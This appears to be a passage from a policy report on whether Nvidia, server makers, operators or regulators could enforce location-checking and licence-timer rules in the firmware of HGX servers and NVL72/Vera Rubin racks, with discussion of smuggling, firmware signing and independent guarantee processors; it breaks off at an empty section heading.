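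A regulator could ask for a low rack-wide power limit after a missed deadline. The rack seems to have most of the equipment needed, including a power management controller in the power shelves. But the operator controls this equipment, as it does the power cap on an HGX board. The operator would also have an unusually strong reason to lift the limit, because it would slow all 72 GPUs.

### Nine servers or one rack

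Seventy-two GPUs can come as nine HGX servers or one NVL72 rack. The comparison below is between x86 servers with Hopper boards and a GB200-type rack, except where Vera Rubin is mentioned.

| | Nine HGX servers | One NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Host BMCs | 9 | 18 |
| HMCs | 9 | 18 |
| Control of the NVLink switches | Fabric Manager in each server's operating system | NVOS on nine switch trays, each with a BMC |
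| Largest NVLink group | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| CPU firmware | Outside Nvidia's GPU package | Inside Nvidia's HMC bundle |
| Loss of one server or compute tray | 8 GPUs, or 11 percent | 4 GPUs, or 6 percent |
| Loss of one switch chip or tray | GPU programs fail to launch on one server | A Vera Rubin rack keeps running |

The rack has more controllers, but their firmware comes from fewer suppliers. Nvidia would have to reach twice as many HMCs as it would for 72 GPUs on HGX baseboards, but it could also write rules for the CPUs and the fabric. The operator would have fewer parts from other companies to use instead.

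Disabling one component has a limited effect whether the operator uses HGX servers or a rack. If one GPU fails in an HGX server, Fabric Manager leaves it out and connects the rest. If a switch chip fails, the whole server may be unusable after its next start, but the other eight servers keep running. The Vera Rubin rack can keep running while administrators replace a switch tray, and even with several switch trays missing. Nvidia built this tolerance to reduce downtime, but it also means turning off one switch tray wouldn't stop a determined operator.

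The leader switch is the closest thing to a central control for the fabric, but the administrator assigns that role to one of nine switch trays, and another tray could presumably take it over. A rule in NVOS would therefore have to be installed on all nine. Stopping every GPU from one place would require cutting the rack's power or cooling, both of which are in the operator's building.

### Moving a rack or a single tray

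A Vera Rubin NVL72 weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), so nobody will carry a full rack out of a data center unnoticed, but smugglers of AI hardware do not normally work that way. A shipment of 2,400 chips, the number in CNAS's Malaysian case, would fill about 33 NVL72 racks weighing some 60 tonnes in total, an ordinary job for a freight company. Nvidia also promotes the rack's standard 19-inch width as making shipping simpler.

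Electricity and cooling at the destination are harder to arrange. The metal bars that distribute power inside the newest racks can carry up to 5,000 amperes, which is 250 kilowatts at about 50 volts, a common level for such equipment. The rack's actual consumption should be lower. For comparison, nine Hopper baseboards together draw at most 62 kilowatts, not counting the rest of each server.

The rack also needs liquid cooling. Nvidia designed the newest version for coolant that enters at 45°C, supplied by a distribution unit connected to the building's water system. An ordinary server room would not have this equipment. But coolant this warm makes the requirements easier to meet, because in many climates a data center can cool it with outside air and needs less refrigeration. The need for liquid cooling narrows a smuggler's choice of sites, but any country that is building large AI facilities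 will probably have some suitable data centers.

These obstacles are much weaker for single trays. The rack's 27 trays average less than 67 kilograms each, since that figure also includes the weight of the frame, cables and power shelves. The newest trays have no loose cables or hoses inside, which makes them quicker to service. A compute tray has its own CPUs, GPUs and management controllers, so it is close to a complete four-GPU server.

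A smuggled compute tray would still need the right power connection and coolant. But the Blackwell rack design is public, and Nvidia counts more than 80 partners in its supply chain, so a smuggler might be able to buy an empty rack with the necessary fittings. It is also unclear whether the GPUs can start without an NVLink switch. If they can, a handful of compute trays would be useful on their own; otherwise, the smuggler would need a switch tray as well.

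With a tray removed, the original rack's default partition would list 68 GPUs instead of 72. An administrator would see the same count if a tray had failed or been sent for repair, and a regulator would see nothing unless the operator had to report it. A location rule for racks should therefore require proof from every GPU, or at least a signed list of the GPUs present. Otherwise the remaining 68 could keep passing the monthly check after the first tray had left the country.

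## How much control have server makers lost to Nvidia?

Server makers have lost much of the hardware design to Nvidia. With Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, many are also losing assembly of the compute tray. They have lost far less control over firmware, mainly because they never wrote or signed the GPU board's firmware. Most can still supply the host BMC, which would let them add a weaker version of the 30-day rule without Nvidia's help.

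### From the HGX server to the Vera Rubin tray

The industry numbers the stages of building a server. At level 6 (L6), a factory mounts chips on circuit boards. At L10, it has a complete, tested server or compute tray. L11 is a finished rack, and L12 is a group of racks that works as a cluster.

In an HGX server, Nvidia supplies the GPU board and the server maker designs the machine around it. Customers can still buy the newest GPUs this way. For example, the Taiwanese server maker Pegatron offers a server that combines the eight-GPU Rubin board with two Intel processors, and fits up to nine of them in one rack (Pegatron, 2026). But HGX is no longer the main format. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs go into rack-scale systems, according to *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

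For the GB200 rack, Nvidia sold server makers a board called Bianca, which carries two GPUs, a Grace CPU and the CPU's memory. A compute tray holds two of these boards. Many companies bought the boards, added the remaining parts and sold the finished trays to their own clients. The GB300 tray followed the same pattern. Its front half, which holds the power, storage, management and some of the network parts, varied widely among large customers.

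Vera Rubin leaves less room for such differences. Cables were the main point of failure when factories assembled Blackwell trays, so Nvidia removed the cables from the new tray. It has ten modules, including a central circuit board that the others plug into. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia lets customers change only three: the power delivery module, the BlueField-4 network module and the management module. Even these must match the size and connectors of Nvidia's design.

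Server makers have lost smaller choices as well as design work. Blackwell customers could choose between a 72-GPU rack and a less dense version that spread the GPUs over two racks, but Rubin's rack comes in one version. Nvidia also buys the CPU memory itself, whereas the companies that assemble AMD's competing Helios rack buy part of the memory and can choose its supplier.

| | HGX server | GB200 rack | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
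|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the GPU board | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Designs the server or tray | Server maker | Nvidia, with changes by server makers and large customers | Same as GB200, with a highly customised front half | Nvidia, except for three modules of fixed size |
| Supplies the host BMC firmware | Server maker or a firmware company | Server maker, firmware company or large customer | Same as GB200 | Probably the same as GB200 |
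| Designs the rack | Server maker or operator | Nvidia, in two versions | Nvidia | Nvidia, in one version |
| Assembles the server or tray | Server maker | Many server makers | Many server makers | Mostly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron |
| Assembles the rack | Server maker or operator | Server makers | Server makers | Server makers |

On machines sold under the DGX name, Nvidia takes the server maker's place in every column.

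### The J.P. Morgan report

In November 2025 a claim circulated that Nvidia would go further and sell its partners complete L10 trays. *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*, in Tom's Hardware, attributed the claim to J.P. Morgan via a social-media account and called it unofficial. Under the reported plan, Nvidia would deliver each Vera Rubin tray with its processors, memory, network cards, power parts and cooling installed. Tom's Hardware put the tray at about 90 percent of a server's cost and compared the plan with the GB200's Bianca board, which it placed at L7 or L8.

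Server makers would still build the outer chassis around the tray, install power supplies and rack cooling, test the finished system and support it afterwards. Tom's Hardware also expected them to add "their own BMC and management stack". If that is right, server makers would keep the host BMC even under the strongest version of the claim.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's view that Nvidia would also buy the cooling modules, chassis and cables, instead of leaving this to the cloud companies and their chosen server makers.

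Wistron, one of the Taiwanese companies that build these systems, was asked about the plan on its earnings call that month. According to TrendForce, citing Wccftech, Wistron said it was still doing the work, so the change had no major impact and was generally positive for its business. This neither confirms nor denies the claim, because a contract manufacturer can go on building the same trays while its customer changes from a cloud company to Nvidia, and may not mind the change if its order books are full.

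The J.P. Morgan report gave the power of a Rubin GPU as 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts when the higher figure was still unannounced. Chu and colleagues later largely confirmed this, giving the same two numbers but explaining that they are two power settings for one product. This makes it more likely that the bank had good sources, but we can learn little from it about the contracts between Nvidia and its partners.

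### What production has confirmed

The claim stayed unofficial into 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* still attributed it to "market rumors". In March, Wang's *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* reported that the tray's design was not final and that Nvidia wanted more suppliers.

The February 2026 account by Chu and colleagues is more specific than the J.P. Morgan claim and somewhat weaker. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron could assemble the trays on automated lines. Smaller server makers could have one of these three build their trays or assemble them by hand, which the modular design makes much easier than it was for Blackwell. So a small server maker would not have to accept a finished tray, but it would have a strong reason to do so.

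Nvidia has since confirmed the automation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that assembling a tray took five minutes, compared with two hours for Blackwell. By July, Nvidia put the figure at one minute. *輝達雙引擎發動！新一代產品價格翻倍 廣達、緯穎等業績將起飛*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, adds that robot arms do all of this work. A Foxconn subsidiary assembled the first production rack, which went to Microsoft, and Wistron has also started volume production.

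Public evidence does not establish who sells the finished trays to whom. In its announcement of full production, Nvidia (2026) wrote that Taiwan's leading server makers were manufacturing Vera Rubin systems at scale, but it did not describe the sales arrangements. Foxconn might build the trays for Nvidia to sell, or it might buy the modules from Nvidia and sell the trays itself.

Other server makers remain in the market. Wiwynn (2026), which developed its Vera Rubin systems with Wistron, still advertises its own server design and L10 and L11 production. ASUS sells a Vera Rubin rack under its own brand and planned to increase shipments in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). Compal may soon join the tray builders: 聯合新聞網's *仁寶出頭天 躋身輝達鏈* reports that investors expect Compal to start volume production of Vera Rubin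 servers in early 2027 and to take on L10 and L11 work. The limit of three automated suppliers may therefore not last beyond the first year.

Some server makers have shifted their work to the facilities that house the racks. Supermicro sells plans for whole data centers in units of 16 racks, or 1,152 GPUs, including the cooling, power distribution and site equipment (Supermicro, 2026). This gives Supermicro no more control over which firmware the GPUs accept as valid.

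### A factory does not need the signing key

A company that builds a tray can load firmware onto it without being able to change that firmware. To load it, Foxconn's factory needs only a copy of the file Nvidia signed. If Foxconn wrote its own version of the HMC firmware, the root of trust should reject it.

Nvidia also controls the root of trust's firmware, which does the checking, because its signed HMC package includes that firmware. A server maker therefore cannot use an ordinary update to replace it with something more permissive.

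The names of Nvidia's firmware files suggest how it divides the work with server makers. For its own GB200 and GB300 trays, Nvidia publishes a host BMC package whose name contains "DGX", its brand for complete machines, and an HMC package whose name contains "HGX". Nvidia probably writes the host BMC firmware as a server maker and the HMC firmware as a supplier to all server makers. File names are only indirect evidence, but the separate BMC and HMC updates on Lenovo's tray are consistent with this interpretation.

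Moving tray assembly from many companies to three gives Nvidia no new signing power, because Nvidia already had that power over the HGX board when server makers still designed almost everything else.

Central assembly could help enforce a compute rule in other ways. If Nvidia's contractors build nearly all the trays, Nvidia can more easily control which firmware version each tray ships with. It could also keep a complete list of serial numbers, so that a regulator would know which trays should be reporting. Both would help much less with a retrofit than with new machines, because the trays to be retrofitted have already left the factory.

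### The host BMC and independent firmware

The best evidence that server makers have kept some control is the host BMC. Dell has iDRAC, and Cisco manages its eight-GPU server through its own BMC. These companies also influence which Nvidia firmware their customers install. Dell distributes the Hopper board's firmware as a "Dell update package", which iDRAC checks against its list of installed hardware before proceeding with the update. Cisco tells customers to check their combination of firmware and drivers against a compatibility list before they install an operating system. Both companies can delay an update or advise against it without Nvidia's signing key.

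A small server maker without its own host BMC firmware can buy it from a company other than Nvidia. AMI (2025) offers BMC firmware for machines with Nvidia's Grace CPUs and Blackwell GPUs, as well as for servers with Intel and AMD processors. It also supplies UEFI firmware, which starts the main processor and loads the operating system.

AMI's independence has limits, though. It says its firmware meets Nvidia's performance and qualification standards, and it calls itself a "trusted route to market" for Nvidia's firmware. AMI depends on early access to Nvidia's hardware, so it would probably hesitate to ship a BMC that blocked Nvidia's updates. Nvidia could use that dependence as leverage without holding any key to AMI's software.

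The UEFI firmware is a less certain case. Lenovo has administrators update it separately from the BMC and the HMC on its GB300 tray. The update command labels the file as belonging to the "HGX" platform, which suggests that the file goes to the part of the tray that Nvidia controls. An outside company may therefore write this firmware but need Nvidia's approval before the tray accepts it, though it is unclear who signs the file.

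The host BMC's hardware can also be replaced in many designs. In servers based on MGX, Nvidia's family of modular designs, the BMC sits on a removable module. ServeTheHome's *Gigabyte Shows Axiado BMC for NVIDIA MGX Systems* describes an alternative module that Gigabyte showed in 2024. It used a chip from Axiado, a challenger to the dominant supplier Aspeed, and could run either AMI's software or the open-source OpenBMC. ServeTheHome had heard that the Axiado part would cost only a few dollars more.

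The Vera Rubin tray uses a tighter form of this arrangement. Chu and colleagues list the management module as one of three that customers may change, and large cloud companies usually install their own. Some are considering merging it with the power module. Nvidia's optional BlueField-4 module includes another BMC chip, so the tray can contain management computers besides the host BMC and the HMC.

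### What Nvidia publishes and what it keeps

Nvidia calls MGX an "open source" design, a term that in software normally means anyone may read, change and reuse the code. The MGX publications are mostly about hardware. Nvidia describes its GB200 contribution to the Open Compute Project as key portions of the "electro-mechanical design", and in October 2025 it announced plans to also contribute the Vera Rubin rack and the improvements to the compute tray.

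A server maker can use these documents to build a rack that accepts another company's trays, or a power shelf that fits several racks. Nvidia advertises this kind of mixing, and when it made the announcement, more than 50 companies were preparing parts or systems for the Vera Rubin design.

However, a company that used a drawing of the tray to copy the chassis perfectly would still have to buy the GPUs and NVLink switches from Nvidia. Publishing the position of a connector also doesn't reveal the source code or signing key for the HMC's firmware.

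Some of the written instructions are not fully public either. Nvidia's manual for the NVLink switches cites a rack specification and integration guide for the GB200 NVL72 by its document number in NVOnline, the partner portal. Server makers with access to the portal can presumably read the guide, but a researcher who wants to check how the rack would behave under a compute rule may have to ask Nvidia or one of its partners.

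An open design therefore makes it easier to compete in metalwork, cooling and management modules, but does little to help anyone change the rules built into the GPU board.

### Which of the five powers have moved?

The comparison below covers what the server maker holds on two kinds of machine, leaving aside hyperscalers that design their own.

| Power | HGX server with x86 processors | Vera Rubin rack |
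|---|---|---|
| Writing | Host BMC and UEFI firmware, often with a supplier such as AMI | Host BMC firmware, and possibly some UEFI firmware |
| Signing | Normally the same firmware | Host BMC firmware; unclear for UEFI |
| Installing | Provides the update tools and packages; the operator runs them | Much the same |
| Operating | Little after delivery, unless it has a service contract | Much the same |
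| Withholding | BMC updates, support and many spare parts | BMC updates and support, but fewer spare parts of its own |

Who writes and signs the firmware has changed less than the hardware has. Server makers had no control over the GPU board's firmware in HGX servers, and they have none in the rack. They have lost control mostly over the main processor. In HGX servers, they chose an Intel or AMD processor and supplied its UEFI firmware. In the rack, Nvidia chooses the processor and provides at least part of its firmware.

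Server makers have lost the most control over *withholding* hardware. When a server maker designed the motherboard, a customer with a broken one had to go back to that company for a replacement. In a Vera Rubin tray, the equivalent part is a module that Nvidia designs and a contractor builds. If Nvidia refused to supply replacements to a customer that had missed its location checks, the server maker could not easily make a substitute. The refusal would take effect slowly, because the customer would notice it only when something broke.

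The operator mostly controlled *installing* and *operating* before the move to racks and still does. Even if Nvidia supplied L10 trays, its employees would not be logging in to them. The shift described in the J.P. Morgan report is important for server makers' profits, but it hardly changes who could switch off a GPU in a working data center.

### A 30-day rule from a server maker

A server maker could still add a version of the 30-day rule by itself. It would write the timer into the host BMC's firmware, sign the new version and send it to customers as an ordinary update. Each month the BMC would have to obtain a licence from the server maker. If it missed the deadline, it would switch the server off and keep it off until a licence arrived.

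None of this requires new code from Nvidia, because the host BMC already controls the server's power and normally relays the administrator's requests to the HMC. But slowing the GPUs down, as the rule in the example requires, would be less dependable. Chu and colleagues note that users can set the GPUs' maximum power in software, so an operator might be able to raise the limit from the server's operating system, where the host BMC could not prevent this. The server maker would then have to rely on switching the server off, which is a blunter penalty.

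The location test would have a more serious gap. The host BMC could answer a timed ping and sign the reply with its own key, but this would prove only where the BMC was. It could also request an attestation from each GPU to check that the same eight were still attached. If an operator moved the GPU board into another company's server, the first BMC could report the board missing, but the GPUs would run normally in the new server because only the first BMC enforced the rule.

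An operator could also avoid the timer by replacing the host BMC module that contains it. The standard connectors that let Gigabyte offer an alternative module could make this possible. The replacement would need firmware that works with the particular server or tray, so this may be beyond a small company, but it would be much easier for a large cloud company that already designs such modules.

The rule would also cover only one server maker's machines. Nvidia's announcement of full production lists 29 companies as system builders or as software and storage partners, and a customer who disliked Dell's timer could buy from another server maker. To prevent that, a government would have to bind every server maker that sells these systems, while a rule in Nvidia's GPU firmware could apply to all of their machines.

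Nvidia could not ignore the server makers either. To implement its own version of the rule, it might need each of them to release a host BMC update, and a Dell customer who relies on Dell's update packages would get the rule only after Dell released a package containing it.

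## Can operators refuse or replace Nvidia's firmware?

Operators can refuse Nvidia's firmware updates, because they decide what to install on their own machines. They can also replace several of the controllers and network cards around the GPUs, but not the GPU board's own firmware, which needs Nvidia's signature. Nvidia would have to persuade or pressure the operator to install the 30-day rule on a working server. It has strong leverage over a company that needs more GPUs but very little over a smuggler.

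### What a signature controls

It is tempting to reason that Nvidia signs the firmware, so Nvidia controls the machine. That conclusion needs four claims:

1. The GPU board runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. New firmware reaches the board once Nvidia has signed it.
3. An operator cannot go without new firmware for long.
4. An operator who has installed a restriction cannot undo it.

The best-supported claim is that the board runs only signed firmware, though this protection has limits. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for the British research agency ARIA, warn that an attacker with physical access can sometimes get a device to accept firmware with an invalid signature. Because such attacks require physical access, they are more of a worry with a smuggler than with a public company.

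New firmware reaches the board only when the operator acts. On a DGX B200, the administrator can start an update over the management network or from the server's operating system. Nvidia's update tool then displays a confirmation prompt, unless the administrator has chosen to skip it. Nvidia's public manuals describe no way for the company to start an update itself.

Nvidia can therefore stop an operator from running firmware it has not approved, and an operator can refuse Nvidia's changes to firmware that already works. In a retrofit, the operator can refuse the update that adds the timer. Nvidia's signature protects the timer only once it is on the board, and only if the device also blocks a return to the old version. Whether a retrofit succeeds then depends largely on whether the operator can do without new firmware.

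### Staying offline

The operator also owns the network that leads to the controllers, and can isolate it from the internet or unplug it. Nvidia says that customers can, for example, leave the BMC's network port on the GB200 switch tray unconnected and use the BMC's functions through NVOS instead.

Nvidia supports some customers whose whole data center has no outside connection. Checking an attestation requires the public keys of genuine devices, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already lets customers do this check offline. Defence contractors and banks may have good reasons to stay offline, so a regulator could not treat a server's lack of outside contact as proof of smuggling.

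If a rule relied on a command from Nvidia to slow a server down, an operator could defeat it by disconnecting the server. The 30-day timer avoids this problem because the GPUs slow down unless a licence arrives. An honest operator with an offline data center could bring the licence in as a file. The location test would be harder to run offline because a timed ping needs a live connection. Someone would have to install a trusted device inside the building to answer the ping on the servers' behalf, or inspect the servers in person.

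### What large operators build themselves

Hyperscalers change far more than the update schedule. The best-documented example is Catalina, Meta's version of the NVL72. Meta (2024) announced it as a modular system based on Nvidia's Blackwell rack, with a rack that supplies up to 140 kilowatts, Meta's Wedge 400 network switch, and a rack management controller.

At Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, Meta engineers Arnold and Bowman (2025) presented the company's reasons for modifying the standard rack and its custom boards. One change was to the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. A standard GB200 compute tray has four GPUs and two CPUs, but Meta's Catalina tray has two of each, according to Lockwood, whose website documents large computing systems. Meta therefore spreads 72 GPUs over two racks and cables them into one NVLink system. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture* had predicted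 that Meta would use a custom board called Ariel instead of Bianca, because its content recommendation systems need more CPU cores and memory per GPU.

Meta also built a separate tray for its rack management controller. The abstract of a Meta talk, *Catalina* (OCP APAC Summit, 2025), links this tray to the difficulties of liquid cooling, such as detecting and responding to leaks. According to the abstract, Meta used existing industry products and made only "targeted customizations" to put the system into service sooner.

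According to Petrie and Aarne, Amazon installs another manufacturer's network cards in place of Nvidia's in its NVL72 systems. Amazon's Nitro system already uses Amazon's own cards to keep its cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

Smaller operators can change parts too. Cloudflare, an internet services company, runs the open-source OpenBMC on its servers' BMCs. Its *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) cites transparent, auditable firmware as the benefit. Nvidia's tray design also allows such choices, with a modular front bay that Norton (2025) described in *Case Study*, an Nvidia talk on the GB200 and GB300.

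| Part | Example of an operator's choice | Effect on a timer in the HMC and GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Host BMC firmware | Cloudflare runs OpenBMC | Timer stays, but the operator could block updates and licences |
| Network cards | Amazon uses another manufacturer's cards | Timer stays |
| Rack management | Meta built its own controller tray | Timer stays |
| CPU and GPU layout | Meta uses two CPUs and two GPUs per tray | Timer stays if the board still uses Nvidia's firmware |
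| HMC firmware | No public example | Could remove the HMC's part of the timer, but needs Nvidia's signature |

*Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train* (Larabel, 2024) reports that Nvidia uses OpenBMC, which is open source, on its high-end AI servers. If the HMC is one of the controllers that run it, an operator may be able to read and modify much of the code. The board should still reject the modified version because it would lack a valid signature.

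Hyperscalers may have more influence before Nvidia writes the firmware. Ramachandran and Wu report in *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* that AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed on common requirements for managing GPUs remotely, and on tests of whether a product meets them. The hyperscalers could use the same group to oppose a governance function, or to insist that it work the same way on AMD's accelerators.

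### Nvidia's leverage over updates

Nvidia's leverage comes from things that operators want from it: drivers, security fixes, support and more GPUs.

**Drivers.** A driver is the software that lets the server's operating system use the GPU. Nvidia could release one that works only with new GPU-board firmware. Nvidia's release notes for the GB300 rack list an HMC bundle, driver 580.105.08 and CUDA 13.0.1 as versions that Nvidia tested together, but they do not show that the driver requires that bundle.

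A strict requirement would put more pressure on operators as new AI software came to need newer drivers. But an operator could still run existing programs with the old driver and firmware. The GB300 list also includes source code for the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system. An operator could probably remove a check from that code, so Nvidia would have to put the check in signed code on the GPU.

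Operators that rent machines to outside customers, such as hyperscalers, have a strong reason to fix serious security flaws quickly. If a fix comes in the same package as the 30-day timer, they have to accept both. One such flaw, which Nvidia disclosed in 2025 and which is listed in Enginsight's vulnerability database, shows that the HMC's protection can depend on the host BMC. A smuggler who keeps his machines on a private network has much less to fear from this flaw, and so has less reason to install the fix.

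Using security fixes this way would also lead some honest operators to delay updates while they check them for new restrictions, leaving their servers vulnerable in the meantime. Nvidia could release the fixes separately, but it would then lose the leverage.

Nvidia can limit technical support to customers with up-to-date firmware. It already expects customers who want support for AI Enterprise, its paid software suite, to use certified systems, according to Newsom's *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide*. But when another company makes the server, that company usually provides the warranty. Nvidia would need server makers such as Dell or Lenovo to refuse repairs, and they might prefer to keep their customers.

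Contracts are probably Nvidia's strongest leverage, because Nvidia controls who gets the next shipment. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become Nvidia Cloud Partners. That status brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Later that month, Nvidia announced it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States.

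At least some sellers are willing to accept such terms. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) cites Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with an office in Malaysia. He worried that new US export rules would slow business with properly vetted customers, but said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

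Nvidia has also warned the neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

Nvidia could cover firmware in its contracts in the same way. A customer might have to install each governance update within 60 days and send attestations to prove it. Nvidia could do this without a login to the customer's servers, but it would need a credible penalty. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures for its new requirements. The threat of lost supply also weakens once a customer has all the GPUs it wants.

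### Licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already sells software that slows GPUs down when a customer lacks a licence. The software, vGPU, lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.) The version for AI and similar work is vGPU for Compute, and Nvidia's *Licensing* describes how it enforces the licence:

1. The virtual machine starts at full speed and requests a licence from a licence server.
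2. If it has not received one after 20 minutes, its computing performance falls to an idle level.
3. If it receives a licence, it keeps it until it shuts down. If it loses contact with the server in the meantime, it has seven days by default before the slowdown begins.
4. Full performance returns as soon as it has a valid licence again.

Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, an earlier edition for graphics products, describes a harsher second stage. Programs that use CUDA slow down after 20 minutes without a licence and stop working after 24 hours.

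| | vGPU for Compute licence | 30-day location rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs | A licence from Nvidia | Proof of the server's country |
| Time allowed | 20 minutes without a licence, or 7 days after losing contact | 30 days |
| Penalty | Computing falls to an idle level | GPUs run slowly |
| Where the restriction runs | Nvidia's vGPU software | HMC and GPU firmware |
| Who can run the licence server | Nvidia or the customer | Nvidia or a regulator |
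| GPUs used without vGPU | Not covered | Covered |

Nvidia's working licence service is a useful precedent for the timer and the slowdown. Customers accept a product that becomes almost useless if they stay out of contact for too long. The software restores performance automatically, so neither side has to visit the server after a temporary fault.

The licensing system is a poor precedent for restraining a hostile operator, because a customer can host the licence server and change its seven-day period. That may be acceptable for counting paid licences, but a location rule could not let operators set their own deadlines.

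The operator can also avoid the licence by not using vGPU. According to Newsom, Nvidia requires the licence server only for vGPU for Compute drivers. Rafay, which sells software for running GPU clouds, lists the paid licence as optional for ordinary CUDA work run directly on the physical machine ("bare metal"). A company can therefore train a large model on whole GPUs without contacting the licence server.

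This gap is at least partly a commercial choice. For professional 3D graphics, Nvidia's software also restricts physical GPUs on bare metal. For ordinary PC applications on the same kind of machine, Nvidia relies on the licence agreement alone. Its status command reports the product as licensed even if the machine has never requested a licence, so a regulator could not use that status as evidence that the machine had obtained one.

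In 2021, Nvidia sold the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia had said it would not slow down cards it had already sold, so the limiter was not a retrofit. It also said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware protected the limiter, but within weeks it released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit. A compute rule could fail in the same way. One signed release without the restriction would be enough if operators kept copies and the hardware continued to accept them.

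### An independent guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne propose putting the rules in a component that neither Nvidia nor the operator controls alone. In their design, a *guarantee processor* collects data about an accelerator's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. A *secure enclosure* protects the hardware, either by leaving visible evidence of tampering or by disabling the accelerator when it detects an attack.

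The processor's design would be open source, so outsiders could look for hidden surveillance functions. The processor would accept new rules only if enough named parties approved them. Under the 30-day rule, for example, Nvidia might need a regulator and the operator's government to agree before it could shorten the deadline.

The best place for the processor would be inside new accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They allow one to four years for design changes and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old generation to fall out of use. A third party could save time by adding the processor to existing machines, either in an unused drive slot in an NVL72 tray or in place of the network card or management controller.

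#### Which controller would it replace?

Petrie and Aarne treat "Hardware Management Controller" as another name for the BMC, but an Nvidia server has both an HMC and a host BMC. The removable management module they describe follows the DC-SCM industry standard and normally carries the host BMC. Another company could make a replacement without Nvidia's signing key, much as cloud companies already make their own modules. The replacement could read the server's power use, request attestations from the GPUs and switch the server off. As with a server maker's timer, the operator could get around it by moving the GPU board to another server.

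Replacing the HMC would bring the processor closer to the GPUs. But the replacement's maker would need to know how the HMC communicates with the other chips on the board, and Nvidia shares some of its specifications only with partners. The replacement also could not change the GPUs' firmware, because the GPUs would still require firmware signed by Nvidia. Nvidia would have to help, or at least not obstruct the project by changing the interfaces.

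#### Seeing and stopping the work

Neither management controller is on the main path for data between GPUs. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this makes it easier for an attacker to falsify the readings. For stronger guarantees, they suggest an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. A modified network card could do this job, and a company other than Nvidia might be able to build it.

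An NVL72 makes this harder because its 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink, bypassing the network cards. An interlock on those cards could monitor what a job loads and saves over the network and limit jobs that spread across several racks, but it would not detect traffic among GPUs in the same rack. Even on the older H100, NVLink carried up to 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for the connection that leads to the wider network.

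The guarantee processor might instead read the GPU's memory directly. Nvidia lets other companies' devices do this, but its confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data from the operator, blocked such access when Petrie and Aarne wrote. They thought Nvidia might have to change this.

The hardest part is making the GPUs unusable if someone removes the guarantee processor. Nvidia could do this in firmware. Without Nvidia's help, the secure enclosure would have to do it. Petrie and Aarne suggest, among other options, adding capacitors that would destroy critical parts of the chip with excess voltage, which would not require a new chip design. An enclosure would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each Blackwell GPU, and the larger it is, the more often a part inside would need repair. The existing prototype, which measures power use, is much less ambitious.

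An independent controller could therefore observe some activity without Nvidia's cooperation, and an enclosure might eventually let it restrict activity too. But someone would have to open each server to install the controller, which would require the operator's consent. That suits the case Petrie and Aarne have in mind, where a developer or country wants to prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement. It would not help with a smuggler who has no wish to prove compliance.

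### Three operators and the 30-day rule

Suppose Nvidia adds the 30-day timer to an ordinary firmware package for the GPU board.

#### A hyperscaler

A hyperscaler would probably test the package on a few machines and then negotiate. It would mainly worry about an outage. Arnold and Bowman describe Meta's AI clusters as having grown past 100,000 GPUs, and a fault in the licence service could slow all of them at once. The hyperscaler could refuse to install the package unless Nvidia gave it a longer grace period or its own licence server.

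An operator that refused the new firmware would have considerable bargaining power, since Nvidia wants its next order, and it could keep running the old firmware in the meantime. That would be riskier if the new package also fixed a serious security flaw. The operator could not remove the timer on its own, so it might ask Nvidia to sign a version without one. Nvidia would have to tie that version to particular boards, because otherwise a leaked copy could run on every similar machine.

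A regulator might reasonably accept this refusal. A hyperscaler's data centers are large, well known and easy to inspect, so other evidence could show where its GPUs are.

#### A neocloud under contract

A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for future GPUs would find it much harder to refuse. Nvidia could require the update as a condition of partner status, then compare attestations with the list of GPUs it had delivered. Without that comparison, the neocloud could update most of its racks and leave the rest on the old firmware without Nvidia knowing.

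The contract would work best on a company that plans to grow. A shell company that exists only to divert one shipment can ignore the threat because it does not expect to order again. Other suppliers, such as data center landlords, may have more influence over that kind of company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, lost its space in a Malaysian data center in April 2026 when the landlord ended its contract, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

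#### The holder of a diverted server

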